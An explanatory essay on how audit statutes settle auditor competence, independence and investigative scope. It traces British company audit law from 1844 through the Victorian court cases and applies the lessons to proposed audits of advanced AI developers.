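# Auditor competence, independence and scope in mandatory audit laws, from company accounts to advanced AI

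## What a statute must settle when it creates an auditor

A mandatory third-party audit is a legally required examination of an organisation by someone outside it, who reports a conclusion. The familiar example is the yearly audit of company accounts, which Parliament first imposed on British joint stock companies in 1844. Lawmakers have since required such audits in other fields, including factory pollution, medical devices, hiring software and, under an Illinois statute of July 2026, the development of advanced AI.

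A statute that creates an auditor must settle whether the auditor is able to find what is wrong (competence), is free to report it (independence), and has both the duty and the power to look where it lies (investigative scope). If the statute leaves one of these questions unanswered, it has a specification gap. It matters a good deal who fills the gap, and someone always does, because no audit can start until someone has picked an auditor and agreed what the auditor will examine.

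### Parties, criteria and conclusions

An audit has three parties: the auditee, which is the organisation under examination; the auditor; and the people who rely on the report, such as shareholders, lenders, a regulator or the public. Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) general standard for audits of things other than past accounts, the auditee may be one of the people who rely on the report but not the only one. The IAASB also defines the "engaging party", who agrees the terms of the work with the auditor. This may be the auditee but not the auditor. A lot of the trouble over independence starts when the auditee takes this role, because the auditor then works for the readers of the report but takes terms, and usually a fee, from the organisation it is examining.

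The auditor also needs audit criteria, the standard against which to judge the auditee. These can be accounting rules, a statute or a company's own code of conduct. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases over three months, with different results for the same firm. Developers of the most capable AI models publish frontier AI frameworks, their written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a legislature could adopt a developer's framework as the audit criteria. A finding that the developer followed its framework would then not show whether the framework was any good. The IAASB requires auditors to check that the criteria are suitable and, if they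 are not, to consider withdrawing, but only where the law allows withdrawal.

A statute must also settle who does the measuring. In a company audit, managers draw up the accounts and the auditor checks them, which the IAASB calls an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring as well. An "audit" of an AI developer could mean reading the company's own test results or running new tests on the model, and the two differ greatly in cost and in the skills they require.

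An assurance level is the degree of confidence an auditor claims for a conclusion. For "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor cuts the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion in positive form, stating that the company has complied with the law in all material respects. For "limited" assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. A hurried reader may well take both as a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, sets out four AI Assurance Levels of its own, from time-bounded audits of a system (AAL-1) to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the auditee (AAL-4). Even at the IAASB's higher level, reasonable assurance, the evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive",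 and a conclusion about a process covers only the period examined.

The expectation gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit covers and what the auditor has a duty to do. The term goes back to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), reports a survey of 11,000 people in eleven countries. When given four closely worded descriptions of an auditor's role, 34% picked the right one. Guessing would have scored about 25%, which is what the British respondents scored. ACCA also found that 55% thought there would be no company failures "if auditors did their job as they should". Someone who thinks the job ought to be bigger could agree with that without being confused about what auditors do now. The answers to that question are therefore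 decent evidence of what people want from an audit, but weaker evidence of what they believe an audit is.

Rule-makers cause some of the gap themselves. In a review of the research, Reiner Quick identifies one part of it as "deficient standards", duties that people can reasonably expect of auditors but that no regulation imposes. This is close to a specification gap, except that a regulator may settle in its rulebook a question that the statute leaves open.

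### Competence, independence and scope

Competence is the knowledge, experience and resources an auditor needs to find what is wrong. The IAASB distinguishes skill in assurance (planning the work, gathering and weighing evidence, reporting) from expertise in the subject being audited. An auditor who lacks that expertise may bring in a specialist, but remains solely responsible for the conclusion and must be involved enough in the specialist's work to accept that responsibility. An accountant auditing an AI developer would rely heavily on specialists, while a machine-learning researcher would have the expertise but lack skill in assurance. The IAASB's framework requires auditors who cannot assemble the necessary competence to decline the engagement, but it leaves that judgment to the auditor, who stands to earn the fee.

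Independence is freedom from ties (ownership, fees, other work, employment, hope of reappointment) that would deter an auditor from reporting what the audit found. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide by the International Federation of Accountants to the profession's ethics code, divides it into independence of mind and independence in appearance, meaning how independent the auditor would seem to a reasonable and informed outsider. The guide lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review (reviewing one's own earlier work), advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A legislature cannot regulate a state of mind, so in practice independence law mostly addresses incentives and appearances, for example by banning shareholdings, restricting other paid work and limiting how long an auditor stays.

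Investigative scope covers what an auditor must examine and which records, people and systems the auditor may reach to do so. Drafters can easily confuse the two. An auditor who has a duty to examine the books but no power of access must report on them even if the directors withhold them. If a statute grants access but imposes no duty, nobody has grounds for complaint when the auditor examines nothing. The IAASB partly addresses restricted access by barring auditors from issuing a clean conclusion when a party's restrictions keep them from evidence the conclusion needs. This works only if the auditor notices the restriction. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems across American industries, cites a study of monitoring in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information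 and interviews beforehand.

The scope of an audit at an AI company is open to debate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine not only publicly released products but also the models a company runs internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A statute that covered only released models would leave those last three areas outside the audit, however good the auditor.

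### Audit quality as a product of probabilities

In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the market-assessed joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, by DeFond and Zhang (2014), is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is harder to break into components. Neither is official, and the IAASB (2021) acknowledges that no definition of audit quality is universally recognized.

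DeAngelo's version is useful because discovery depends mainly on competence and reporting mainly on independence. She also explained why auditors report at all, in an argument that Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise and criticise in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. In her account, auditors bid below cost to win a client and earn the money back in later years, when they know the business and the work is cheaper. A client who threatens to leave puts that later income at risk, so the auditor is tempted to be lenient. But an auditor caught being lenient with one client may lose the others, so a firm with many clients has more to lose and should be more honest. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had demonstrated the learning curve on which this argument depends, and that the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach is vague. If the argument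 does hold, it gives little assurance where auditees are few. An auditor of frontier AI developers might have three or four clients, each a large share of its business.

Both of DeAngelo's probabilities presuppose that the auditor was looking in the right place. For company accounts that is often fair enough. For reading statutes it is not, and the formula needs a term in front:

P(problem reported) = P(in scope) × P(found, given in scope) × P(reported, given found)

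The scope term is an addition to DeAngelo's definition, and the probabilities here are actual chances, where hers were the market's estimates. In an invented example, a serious problem has a 0.9 chance of falling within the audit's scope, a competent auditor then has a 0.8 chance of finding it, and an independent one has a 0.9 chance of reporting it once found. The chance that the problem is reported is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. If the scope term drops to 0.3 and the auditor stays the same, that chance falls to about 0.22. A better auditor could raise it to 0.3 at most, by finding and reporting every problem within scope.

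The formula leaves out problems that an auditor happens to find outside the scope. It also makes the three terms look independent, though changing one may change another. Length of tenure is the best-documented example. Raji and colleagues report that auditors build up knowledge of a particular firm over time, but also that monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Suppose long tenure raises the chance of finding a problem from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of reporting it from 0.9 to 0.7. The product of the three terms drops from 0.65 to 0.57, so the more knowledgeable auditor does the worse audit. Slightly different numbers would reverse that result. Widening the scope can also lower the chance of finding a problem if the same budget has to cover more ground.

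### One clause and its open questions

Consider an invented provision: "each company shall annually retain an independent auditor." It looks like a complete instruction. It fixes the frequency, and the verb "retain" suggests that the company does the hiring. Strictly, it does not even oblige the auditor to examine anything. It leaves open:

- Who qualifies. A chartered accountant, a security consultancy and the chairman's old tutor are all possible.
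- Who appoints, pays and dismisses the auditor. Dismissal is easy to forget, and it matters most just after the auditor has found something.
- What the auditor may see, and whether anyone at the company commits an offence by refusing.
- By what standard the auditor judges, and at what level of assurance.
- Who receives the report: the board, the shareholders, a regulator, everyone. Also whether any of them has to do anything about it.
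- Who disciplines an auditor who does the job badly.

The word "independent" settles none of these, because the clause contains no test for it. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", in which a company checks itself, when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, determines the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. An audit arranged this way could comply with the invented clause.

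### Who fills the gap

If the statute leaves a question open, five parties can settle it. A regulator can make a rule, if the legislature has given it the power. A profession can set a standard, if there is a profession. A court can rule, but only after someone has lost money or suffered harm and sued, and only on the point in dispute. The legislature can amend the act. Or the auditee can set the terms in its engagement letter with the auditor.

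In a mature system, several bodies share the work of setting rules and overseeing auditors. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter on lessons for AI by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes the American arrangement for listed companies: Congress legislates, the securities regulator recognises accounting rules that a private board writes, and a separate oversight board registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors. In a new field, most of these bodies are missing or slow to act, but there is a contract from the start because the auditor and auditee must agree on terms before work can begin.

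Raji and colleagues discuss two voluntary audits that show how companies shape their own audits when they are free to. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit and controlled its scope. The auditor reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring vendor, helped to frame its auditors' questions in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". No statute required either audit, but a statute that required an audit and specified nothing more would not have stopped either company from doing the same.

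### Reasons to leave a question open

Still, there are good reasons to keep some of these answers out of a statute. Audit methods may be immature, and a legislature that writes today's test into law obliges auditors to keep running it after better ones exist, and amendment can take years. The IAASB had the same worry when it redrafted its general standard. In *Proposed ISAE 3000*, it wanted a text that was flexible enough for a very broad range of engagements and would help innovation in an evolving field. A securities-industry association made a similar case to NTIA, praising a "tailored yet flexible approach" to working with regulators. The association represents firms those regulators oversee, so its view calls for some caution, but it could still be right.

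Qualification rules can also create a closed shop. If only members of an existing profession may audit, that profession gains a captive market and can keep out people who know more about the subject. The IAASB itself allows competent practitioners who are not accountants, provided they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding. Raji and colleagues, who oppose loose audit rules, complain that AI policy proposals admit too narrow a set of outside auditors. In a field where a few dozen people may understand the systems, a badly chosen licence requirement could exclude most of them.

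Raji and colleagues, however, argue that auditors with vague mandates produce results that are hard to interpret or enforce. They cite corporate climate disclosure, where some companies disclosed nothing, some used boilerplate and some gave hard figures, despite guidance from the securities regulator. They would have an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of housing law, rather than whether "there is bias". A vague mandate also means that readers who see the word "audited" cannot tell which questions the company answered for itself.

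A statute can leave a question open and still settle who will answer it, and recognizing this resolves much of the disagreement. Legislators who do not know enough to define a competent AI auditor can still name the body that will, set it a deadline, and keep the audited company from having the final say on scope in the meantime. This keeps nearly all the flexibility, but it requires a body with the staff and knowledge to write the rules. Where none exists, the legislature must either write a crude rule itself or accept whatever the company puts in the engagement letter.

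## The first compulsory company audits in Britain, 1844 to 1856

Before 1844, forming a corporation in Britain required a Royal Charter or a private Act of Parliament, both of which were expensive. Many promoters instead ran unincorporated joint stock companies, which sold transferable shares as a corporation does but were partnerships in law. These companies did not have to register their shareholders or show that they had any capital. *'Wealth Makes Worship'* (Taylor, 2002), a history of British attitudes to joint stock business, puts the total invested in companies of all kinds at about £90 million in 1810 and £210 million by 1843.

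Investors who lost money could not count on the courts. In 1837 the promoters of a gold-mining company defeated a claim against them by pleading that the company they had set up was illegal. By 1843, Taylor reports, another judge had begun to resist that defence, but a run of insurance frauds had already pushed the government to act.

In April 1841 the House of Commons agreed to a select committee on joint stock companies "with a view to the prevention of fraud", according to Hansard, the official record of debates. An election cut the committee's work short, and William Gladstone revived it in 1843 as President of the Board of Trade, the minister for commerce. The largest fraud it examined was that of the Independent and West Middlesex Fire and Life Assurance Company. According to Taylor, the gang's leaders were a shoemaker turned smuggler and a footman who also kept a small oil shop. The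 gang offered better terms than competitors and took at least £100,000 from customers. A parliamentary agent who met the smuggler thought him very ignorant, but told the committee that he would have judged the company respectable from the look of its Baker Street office if he had not already been suspicious.

The committee listed the methods such companies used, including false accounts, dividends paid out of capital, and invented votes to outvote the real shareholders. Its main remedy for fraud was compulsory registration and publicity. It also wanted regular audited accounts, mainly to correct mismanagement. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a history written for a later British inquiry into the audit market, quotes the committee's reasoning that accounts would draw attention to a company's real state "if honestly made and fairly audited", so the Act that followed had to ensure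 that the auditing was fair.

### The audit sections of the 1844 Act

The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 let a company incorporate by registering a deed. In return the company had to have auditors, and *Development of the statutory financial audit* sets out the procedure section by section:

1. The deed named one or more auditors (section VII). After that the company appointed auditors every year at a general meeting, and the shareholders had to choose at least one of them. If they chose nobody, the Board of Trade made the appointment (XXXVIII).
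2. The directors had the books balanced and a "full and fair" balance sheet made up (XXXV). They delivered it to the auditors, with the accounts, at least 28 days before the meeting (XXXIX).
3. The auditors could inspect the books at any reasonable time and call on the company's officers and staff for help (XL).
4. Within 14 days the auditors reported to the directors. They either confirmed the accounts or, if they did not see fit to, made a special report (XLI).
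5. The directors sent the balance sheet and the report to every shareholder ten days before the meeting and read the report aloud there (XLII). A copy of both went to the public registry (XLIII).

Some of these early audit rules were fairly good. Auditors could inspect the company's books, the public could see the result of the audit, and a company could not go without an auditor just because its shareholders were apathetic.

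These sections did not require auditors to have any qualifications or bar people with an interest in the company's business. The shareholders had to choose only one auditor, which presumably left the directors free to arrange the rest. The sections also did not specify what an auditor must do before confirming the accounts, so an auditor could trace every payment to a receipt or merely add up the columns. The directors had to produce a full and fair balance sheet, but the auditors did not have to give an opinion on whether it was one. *The Auditor and Fraud Detection* (Saw, 1992), a study of the Companies Acts from 1844 to 1989, concludes that the auditor's role in detecting fraud is "more implicit than explicit". This is a notable omission because the legislation began with a committee on fraud.

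Parliament could not have filled the first gap by requiring auditors to belong to a profession, because accountants had not yet organised one. They formed their first chartered bodies in Scotland in the mid-1850s, and in England and Wales only in 1880. But Parliament could still have barred interested persons from auditing, and the committee had heard why independence mattered. An anonymous merchant told it that auditors chosen by directors "become the tools of the directors" (Edwards and West, 2021, *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence*). The point seems to have made little impression. According to Hansard, when the Commons debated the bill on 3 July 1844, members argued about railways, the powers of the Board of Trade and the bill's drafting, but nobody mentioned auditors.

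### Auditors with a stake in the company

Railways and other public works companies still obtained their own Acts, and the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act 1845* provided standard clauses for those Acts to incorporate. It did restrict who could be an auditor. Unless a company's own Act set some other qualification, every auditor had to own at least one share, could hold no office in the company, and could have no other interest in its concerns. Companies elected two auditors by default. One retired each year but could stand for re-election immediately. The auditors could employ accountants at the company's expense. Their duties were as limited as before. They had to receive and "examine" the accounts, then either make a special report on them or "simply confirm" them.

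The share requirement, which looks backwards to a modern reader, was based on the idea that shareholders had a personal interest in checking that their investment was safe, according to Edwards and West. Auditors who lacked accounting skill could hire an accountant, and some did. The directors of the Aberdeen Railway told shareholders in 1850 that the auditors had appointed a professional accountant, and that most railway companies were now doing so.

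Under today's ethics code, a shareholding is a self-interest threat. The difference from 1845 comes partly from whom the rules protect. In 1845 the concern was the directors, so an auditor counted as independent if he owed them nothing, and he was meant to be loyal to the other shareholders. Modern rules are also meant to protect lenders and future investors, whose interests can conflict with those of the present owners. A shareholder who finds a shortfall in the accounts has a good reason to keep quiet if he can sell his shares before anyone else hears of it. Owning one share also gives an auditor little incentive to challenge the board, because he bears all the unpleasantness of the quarrel and gets only a small part of the benefit. William Quilter, a London accountant, told a committee in 1849 that a man acts more independently when he has no money in the matter. His argument was reasonable,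 although he stood to gain from it as a professional auditor, and his firm later became one of the five largest auditors of quoted companies.

Still, amateur audits could work. *Auditing*, by Maltby and Chandler, describes the cotton mills of late-nineteenth-century Oldham, where ordinary shareholders served as auditors and each shareholder had one vote regardless of wealth. Shareholders went through detailed quarterly accounts at their meetings, and local newspapers reported them. The historian Toms concluded that these shareholders demanded accurate information and got it. It probably helped that the auditor had many attentive fellow shareholders behind him, and that nobody could gain votes by buying more shares.

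Parliament changed the auditor qualification rule for new railway Acts in 1868. The Irish Statute Book's text of section 102 of the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* brackets as omitted only the words that let a company's own Act set a different qualification. Read literally, this change required every auditor of the new railways to hold a share in the company. That would be an odd reform at a time when professional accountants were taking over the work, so the editors may have closed the bracket too early. If the share requirement was also dropped, these railways could elect auditors who were not shareholders. On either reading, auditors still could not hold office in the company.

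### Why the 1844 audits failed

*Development of the statutory financial audit* calls the audit provisions of 1844 ineffective. Shareholders received accounts but could not tell how good they were, because the right to choose one auditor did not ensure that the auditor was independent or competent. However, the paper attributes the failure of the Act as a whole largely to its two-stage registration. Promoters first registered provisionally, giving their names and the company's purpose, and later completed registration by executing a full deed. Some never completed registration but traded as if they had.

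A company named its first auditors in its deed, so a company that stopped at provisional registration had presumably never appointed any. Such companies were outside the audit regime, and better auditor clauses would not have affected them.

The most direct testimony about companies that did have auditors comes from railways, though it applies only partly to companies under the 1844 Act, because railways operated under their own Acts. After the speculative "railway mania" of the 1840s exposed weak audits at several companies, a select committee under Lord Monteagle took evidence in 1849. Edwards and West quote the owner of a railway newspaper, who said that the directors in practice appointed the auditors. William Spackman, a railway agent, explained that the shareholders formally elected the auditors, but the directors had great influence over the voting. The 1845 clauses made this easy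 because companies elected auditors in the same way as directors, so anyone with enough votes to elect a board could also elect an auditor. The 1844 Act also relied on a general meeting to choose auditors, so directors could probably influence the choice there too.

Sir John Easthope, a former chairman of the South Western Railway, said it would be better to have no audit at all than one by an auditor who was not entirely independent of the directors, because "it would be delusive". Several accountants also pressed for independence, but they stood to gain business if companies replaced amateur auditors with professionals. Easthope had no such obvious motive, so his evidence deserves more weight.

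Edwards and West find that shareholders often served as auditors both before and after 1844, and that the practice lasted well into the century. Professional accountants did some audits from early on; a Bristol accountant signed an audit certificate in 1797. Jones, as summarised by Maltby and Chandler, studied what witnesses told company law committees between the 1830s and the 1890s, and found that the scope of audit was "quite restricted" and that there was little sense of the auditor as an independent third party. The witnesses still generally preferred compulsory audit to compulsory publication of accounts, which would have given information to competitors. Some people may therefore have supported audits because audits would disclose little.

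### Robert Lowe's case against compulsion

In 1855 Parliament gave shareholders limited liability, which capped what they could lose if their company failed. This arguably strengthened the case for audits, since creditors could now rely only on the company's assets. Robert Lowe, Vice President of the Board of Trade, drew the opposite conclusion and proposed repealing the 1844 Act in a speech on 1 February 1856, recorded in Hansard.

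Lowe argued that fraudulent traders evaded such rules while honest ones complied. The registrar had testified that the returns companies filed were worthless, and promoters could buy signatures for a shilling or a pint of beer. The rules even helped fraudulent companies, which could advertise themselves as "established by Act of Parliament", a phrase that ignorant people took for official approval. Lowe also argued that each failed restriction would create demand for a stricter one, until the Board of Trade was running the companies. He preferred to rely on individuals with their own money at risk. He thought they would be better than the government at spotting fraud, but would become less watchful if they believed the government was doing it for them.

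False comfort is a real danger, and Easthope made a similar point when he spoke of delusive audits. But Lowe's evidence was almost entirely about registration and paid-up capital. He mentioned auditors once, when he read out a passage from the lawyer Bellenden Ker, who in 1837 had thought it best to leave their appointment to the parties. Lowe gave no evidence that an audit by a competent outsider would fail, and little can have existed, since Parliament had not required one. His own remedy, shareholder vigilance, also depends on information, because shareholders can hardly be vigilant about figures they cannot check.

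The Irish Statute Book's *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* did let one fifth of the shareholders, by number and value, ask the Board of Trade to appoint "competent Inspectors" to examine the company. The section does not define "competent". Lowe also promised that every company would have to file a yearly balance sheet in a set form. According to Maltby and Chandler, the Act made both reporting and audit voluntary, so that requirement seems to have been dropped in Parliament.

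### A better text that no company had to adopt

The 1856 Act moved audit into model articles of association, a schedule of internal rules that a company could adopt whole, alter or replace. Lowe said that the state had no desire to force a constitution on "these little republics". As drafting, though, the optional text was mostly an improvement on the compulsory one, as the audit articles reproduced in *Development of the statutory financial audit* show:

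| | 1844 Act (compulsory) | 1856 model articles (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not audit | No bar | Directors, officers, and anyone interested in the company's transactions other than as a shareholder |
| Access | Books at any reasonable time; help from staff | A list of all books; access at all times; power to question directors and officers |
| Expert help | No provision | Accountants, at the company's expense |
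| What the auditor examines | Accounts and balance sheet | Balance sheet, with accounts and vouchers |
| Conclusion | Confirm, or report specially | An opinion on whether the balance sheet is full and fair and gives a true and correct view |
| Who receives the report | Directors, who pass it on | Shareholders |
| If the company elects nobody | Board of Trade appoints | Board of Trade may appoint if one fifth of shareholders apply |

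The auditors now had a definite question to answer. They could also judge the balance sheet against the particulars that the articles required it to contain. If they had asked the directors for explanations, they had to tell the shareholders whether they had received them and whether they were satisfactory, which made it riskier for directors to withhold them. The articles dropped the idea that an auditor should own a share, but still allowed it. The provision for default appointment was weaker, because it now depended on shareholders organising themselves to apply. The articles still required no skill of the auditor and did not specify how careful an examination had to be, which later courts had to work out.

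The main weakness of the model audit rules was that companies could leave them out. *Development of the statutory financial audit* estimates that the rules did not apply to many companies, "perhaps most". Promoters settled a company's articles at its formation, before most of its future investors had any say, so the people an audit would check could decide whether to have one. Someone planning to pay dividends out of capital could avoid an audit by omitting the eleven articles that provided for it. Parliament did not make audits compulsory again for most companies until 1900.

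## Optional audits, the accountancy profession and the courts, 1856 to 1900

After 1856 the law did not require most British companies to have an audit, and it set no standard of skill or care for auditors. Accountants did most to settle who was competent to audit, by organising a profession that companies wanted to hire. A few court cases about companies that had paid dividends without the profits to cover them settled how thorough an audit had to be.

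### The rise of the chartered accountant

Accountants in Edinburgh obtained a royal charter for their society in 1854, and others in Scotland followed. English accountants formed several societies during the 1870s and merged them in 1880 into the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. The Institute later set examinations, so shareholders who knew nothing about bookkeeping could find out whether a candidate for auditor had passed them. But the charters did not give their members the exclusive right to audit, and a company could still elect an auditor with no training in accounting.

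Accounting firms at first did a great deal of insolvency work, but historians cited by Maltby and Chandler credit auditing with taking them into the "upper echelons". Four of the five leading audit firms in 1995 had predecessors in the top ten of 1891, when the law required hardly any company to have an audit.

Pixley (1901), in the legal manual *Auditors*, recalls that shareholders often used to elect "most incompetent persons" as auditors simply because the candidates owned shares, and occasionally still did. He describes these auditors as amateurs up against professionals, meaning the managers and bookkeepers who falsified the accounts. Pixley was a chartered accountant as well as a barrister, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. But he also reports that every respectable company issuing a prospectus by then named a chartered accountant in it as auditor, which his readers could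 easily have checked. His report covers only companies raising money from the public, and many smaller ones may have gone on using amateurs.

The accounting researchers Watts and Zimmerman, whose argument Maltby and Chandler summarise, treat this history as evidence that markets will supply suitable auditors without a law. Owners want reliable figures and managers want people to believe those figures, so both gain from a credible audit. This argument seems broadly right about competence but is less convincing about independence. Armstrong objected that auditors are agents too, usually hired by the managers they are supposed to check, and may benefit from appearing independent without being so.

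Victorian accountants seem to have understood that their customers were directors and large shareholders. In earlier work, Maltby found that the profession presented itself as their ally against small speculators. Between 1876 and 1900 the auditors of Mintons Ltd sent the company detailed advice on production strategy along with their comments on the accounts. Mintons was in severe financial difficulty and may have welcomed the advice, but giving it gave the auditors a stake in results they would later have to audit. In the Oldham cotton mills, where shareholders had once audited the books themselves, professionals took over only after financial cliques had bought out the local investors. The new owners could watch the bank balances directly and relied little on published or audited accounts.

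*Bank Auditing*, an article in the trade journal *The Accountant*, complains that shareholders supposedly elected a bank's auditor but that he was practically the directors' nominee. If his inquiries seemed too searching, somebody else was nominated at the next meeting. The article was defending auditors against blame for bank frauds, and stressing their weak position helped that defence. But witnesses had described railway audits in much the same way in 1849.

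### The City of Glasgow Bank and the Companies Act 1879

The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878. Falsified balance sheets and profit and loss accounts had hidden massive losses, according to *Development of the statutory financial audit*. Parliament responded with the Companies Act 1879, which made yearly audits compulsory again, but only for banks that registered as limited companies after the Act passed.

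Section 7, which Pixley prints in full, set no qualification for auditors. It did protect them in some ways. The general meeting elected them and fixed their pay, they could inspect the books and question the directors, and they reported to the shareholders. Much of the wording resembles the model articles of 1856, but the compulsory version was weaker than the optional one:

- Section 7 barred only directors and officers, and no longer anyone else with an interest in the company's transactions, so a man who owed the bank money could audit it.
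- Auditors lost the right to hire accountants at the company's expense.
- They no longer had to tell shareholders whether the directors had answered their questions satisfactorily.
- For branches outside Europe, the bank had to show the auditor only the copies and extracts that the branch had sent to head office.
- The auditor still gave an opinion on whether the balance sheet was a true and correct view of the company's affairs, but now only "as shown by the books of the company".

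The last change is surprising in a law that followed a bank fraud. An auditor who compares the balance sheet with the books will catch directors who publish figures that differ from the books, but not those who have also falsified the books. The Court of Appeal did not decide until 1895 how far the phrase excused auditors.

### Leeds Estate v Shepherd: more than arithmetic

According to Pixley, for many years an auditor could simply write "Audited" or "Audited and found correct" at the foot of a company's accounts. Readers could not tell from this whether the auditor had traced the payments or only checked the addition.

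The directors of the Leeds Estate Building and Investment Company had paid dividends out of capital, handing out money that shareholders had invested as though the company had earned it. The auditor had passed the accounts, and in 1887 he became the first to face a claim for such dividends under the Companies Act 1862. Mr Justice Stirling held that an auditor had to do more than check the balance sheet's arithmetic. He had to inquire whether it was substantially accurate, contained the particulars required by the company's articles, and truly represented the company's affairs. The judge treated the improper dividends as the natural and immediate result of the auditor's failure and held him liable for the money, except for payments too old to sue over.

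This greatly widened what auditors had to examine, but part of the duty came from the company's own articles. The Court of Appeal later confirmed that an auditor must read the articles and perform any exceptional duties they impose. Promoters could therefore presumably still get a narrower audit by writing articles that required less of the auditor.

### London and General Bank: a warning to the wrong people

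The London and General Bank dated from 1882, so the 1879 Act applied to it. It lent mainly to a group of companies connected with its chairman, Balfour. According to Lord Justice Rigby's judgment, reprinted in Levy's *Accountants' Legal Responsibility* (1954), the debts of the Balfour companies and a few special borrowers rose from £196,000 to £429,000 between the end of 1889 and the end of 1891, while all other customers together owed about £100,000. The bank's profits consisted largely of interest and commission it charged these borrowers but never really collected, since it kept lending them more.

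The auditors, Theobald and Timms, noticed, and in February 1892 they sent the directors a list of £487,000 in loans that needed "special and very serious consideration". They warned that the make-up of the board made independent judgment difficult. They also wrote that the bank should pay no dividend that year, but Balfour persuaded them to strike out that sentence. They then dropped a line mentioning their report to the board from their certificate to shareholders, because Balfour promised to mention the report in his speech. He did so in a way that attracted no attention. The certificate stated only that the value of the assets was "dependent upon realisation", which is true of any loan. The auditors said nothing at the shareholders' meeting, which voted for a 7% dividend.

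Theobald argued that he only had to check that the balance sheet agreed with the books, which it did. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Lord Justice Lindley said that an auditor must take reasonable care to find out whether the books themselves show the company's true position. Rigby read the words "as shown by the books" as excusing an auditor only for matters that someone had kept out of the books and concealed from him.

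Lindley found that Theobald had investigated properly but had failed in his reporting. Under the 1879 Act the shareholders appointed the auditors, who reported to them directly, and Lindley thought the obvious purpose was to give shareholders independent information. A vague phrase that might lead a suspicious reader to ask questions was not enough, because an auditor's duty was "to convey information, not to arouse inquiry". The court held Theobald liable, jointly with the directors, for the £8,486 dividend paid on the 1891 accounts.

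The judgment also limited the auditor's duties. Lindley said that an auditor need not concern himself with whether managers ran the business prudently or whether the directors were right to declare a dividend, as long as he stated the company's true financial position. An auditor who thought a bank's lending reckless could keep that opinion to himself if the accounts valued the loans fairly.

Better powers of access would have helped too. The trial judge found that borrowers' accounts were generally in credit at the end of the year only because someone had arranged it for the audit, sometimes by passing a loan from the bank through a sister company. He found this largely by comparing the bank's books with the books of other companies in the group, which the auditors had no right to see.

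### Kingston Cotton Mill: relying on the manager

From 1890 to 1893, the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill overstated the quantity and value of the cotton and yarn in stock. This is an easy way to report a false profit, because a company calculates the cost of what it sold by adding its purchases to its opening stock and subtracting its closing stock. Each £1 of overstatement in closing stock therefore adds £1 to profit. It also raises the next year's opening stock, which lowers that year's profit, so the manager has to overstate the stock again to offset the reduction.

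The auditors checked that the totals in the stock journal agreed with its detailed accounts, but did not test the accounts themselves. They entered the stock in the balance sheet "as per manager's certificate". The company paid dividends out of profits it did not have. When the company failed, the liquidator tried to recover the money from the auditors.

Mr Justice Vaughan Williams ordered the auditors to pay. Other books gave the weight of cotton bought and yarn sold each year, and from these the auditors could have worked out roughly how much should be left. Suppose a mill starts the year with 100,000 lb of cotton and no yarn, buys 1,000,000 lb of cotton, and sells 700,000 lb of yarn. At 20 to 25% waste, the average Lindley gave for spinning, that yarn took between 875,000 and 933,000 lb of cotton to make, so between 167,000 and 225,000 lb should remain. If the manager certifies 400,000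 lb, the figure is far too high.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1896. Lindley accepted that this comparison would have exposed the fraud, but did not think reasonable care required it when nobody suspected anything. It was "no part of an auditor's duty to take stock", and an auditor had to rely on somebody skilled to value cotton. The manager had an excellent reputation, the directors trusted him, and Lindley said he had no apparent conflict between interest and duty. Lindley contrasted him with a cashier, whose own account of the cash an auditor could not reasonably accept without inquiry.

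Lord Justice Lopes added that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". An auditor who finds something suspicious should "probe it to the bottom", but he need not hunt for fraud. Until he finds something suspicious, he may assume that the company's "tried servants", meaning employees it has long trusted, are honest. Lopes thought auditors' work laborious and their pay moderate, and did not want to make their duties too onerous. He had agreed to hold Theobald liable only because Theobald had told the directors one thing and certified another to the shareholders.

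Lindley's remark about the manager's interests is the weakest part of the judgment. People judge a manager by his mill's profits, and those profits depended on the figure he was certifying. He had an obvious reason to make the company look successful, even if he stole no cotton.

### What counts as reasonable care

Together, the judgments required auditors to use reasonable care and skill, and to inquire further if anything aroused their suspicion or should have. An auditor was "not an insurer", as Lindley put it, and an undetected fraud did not by itself prove negligence.

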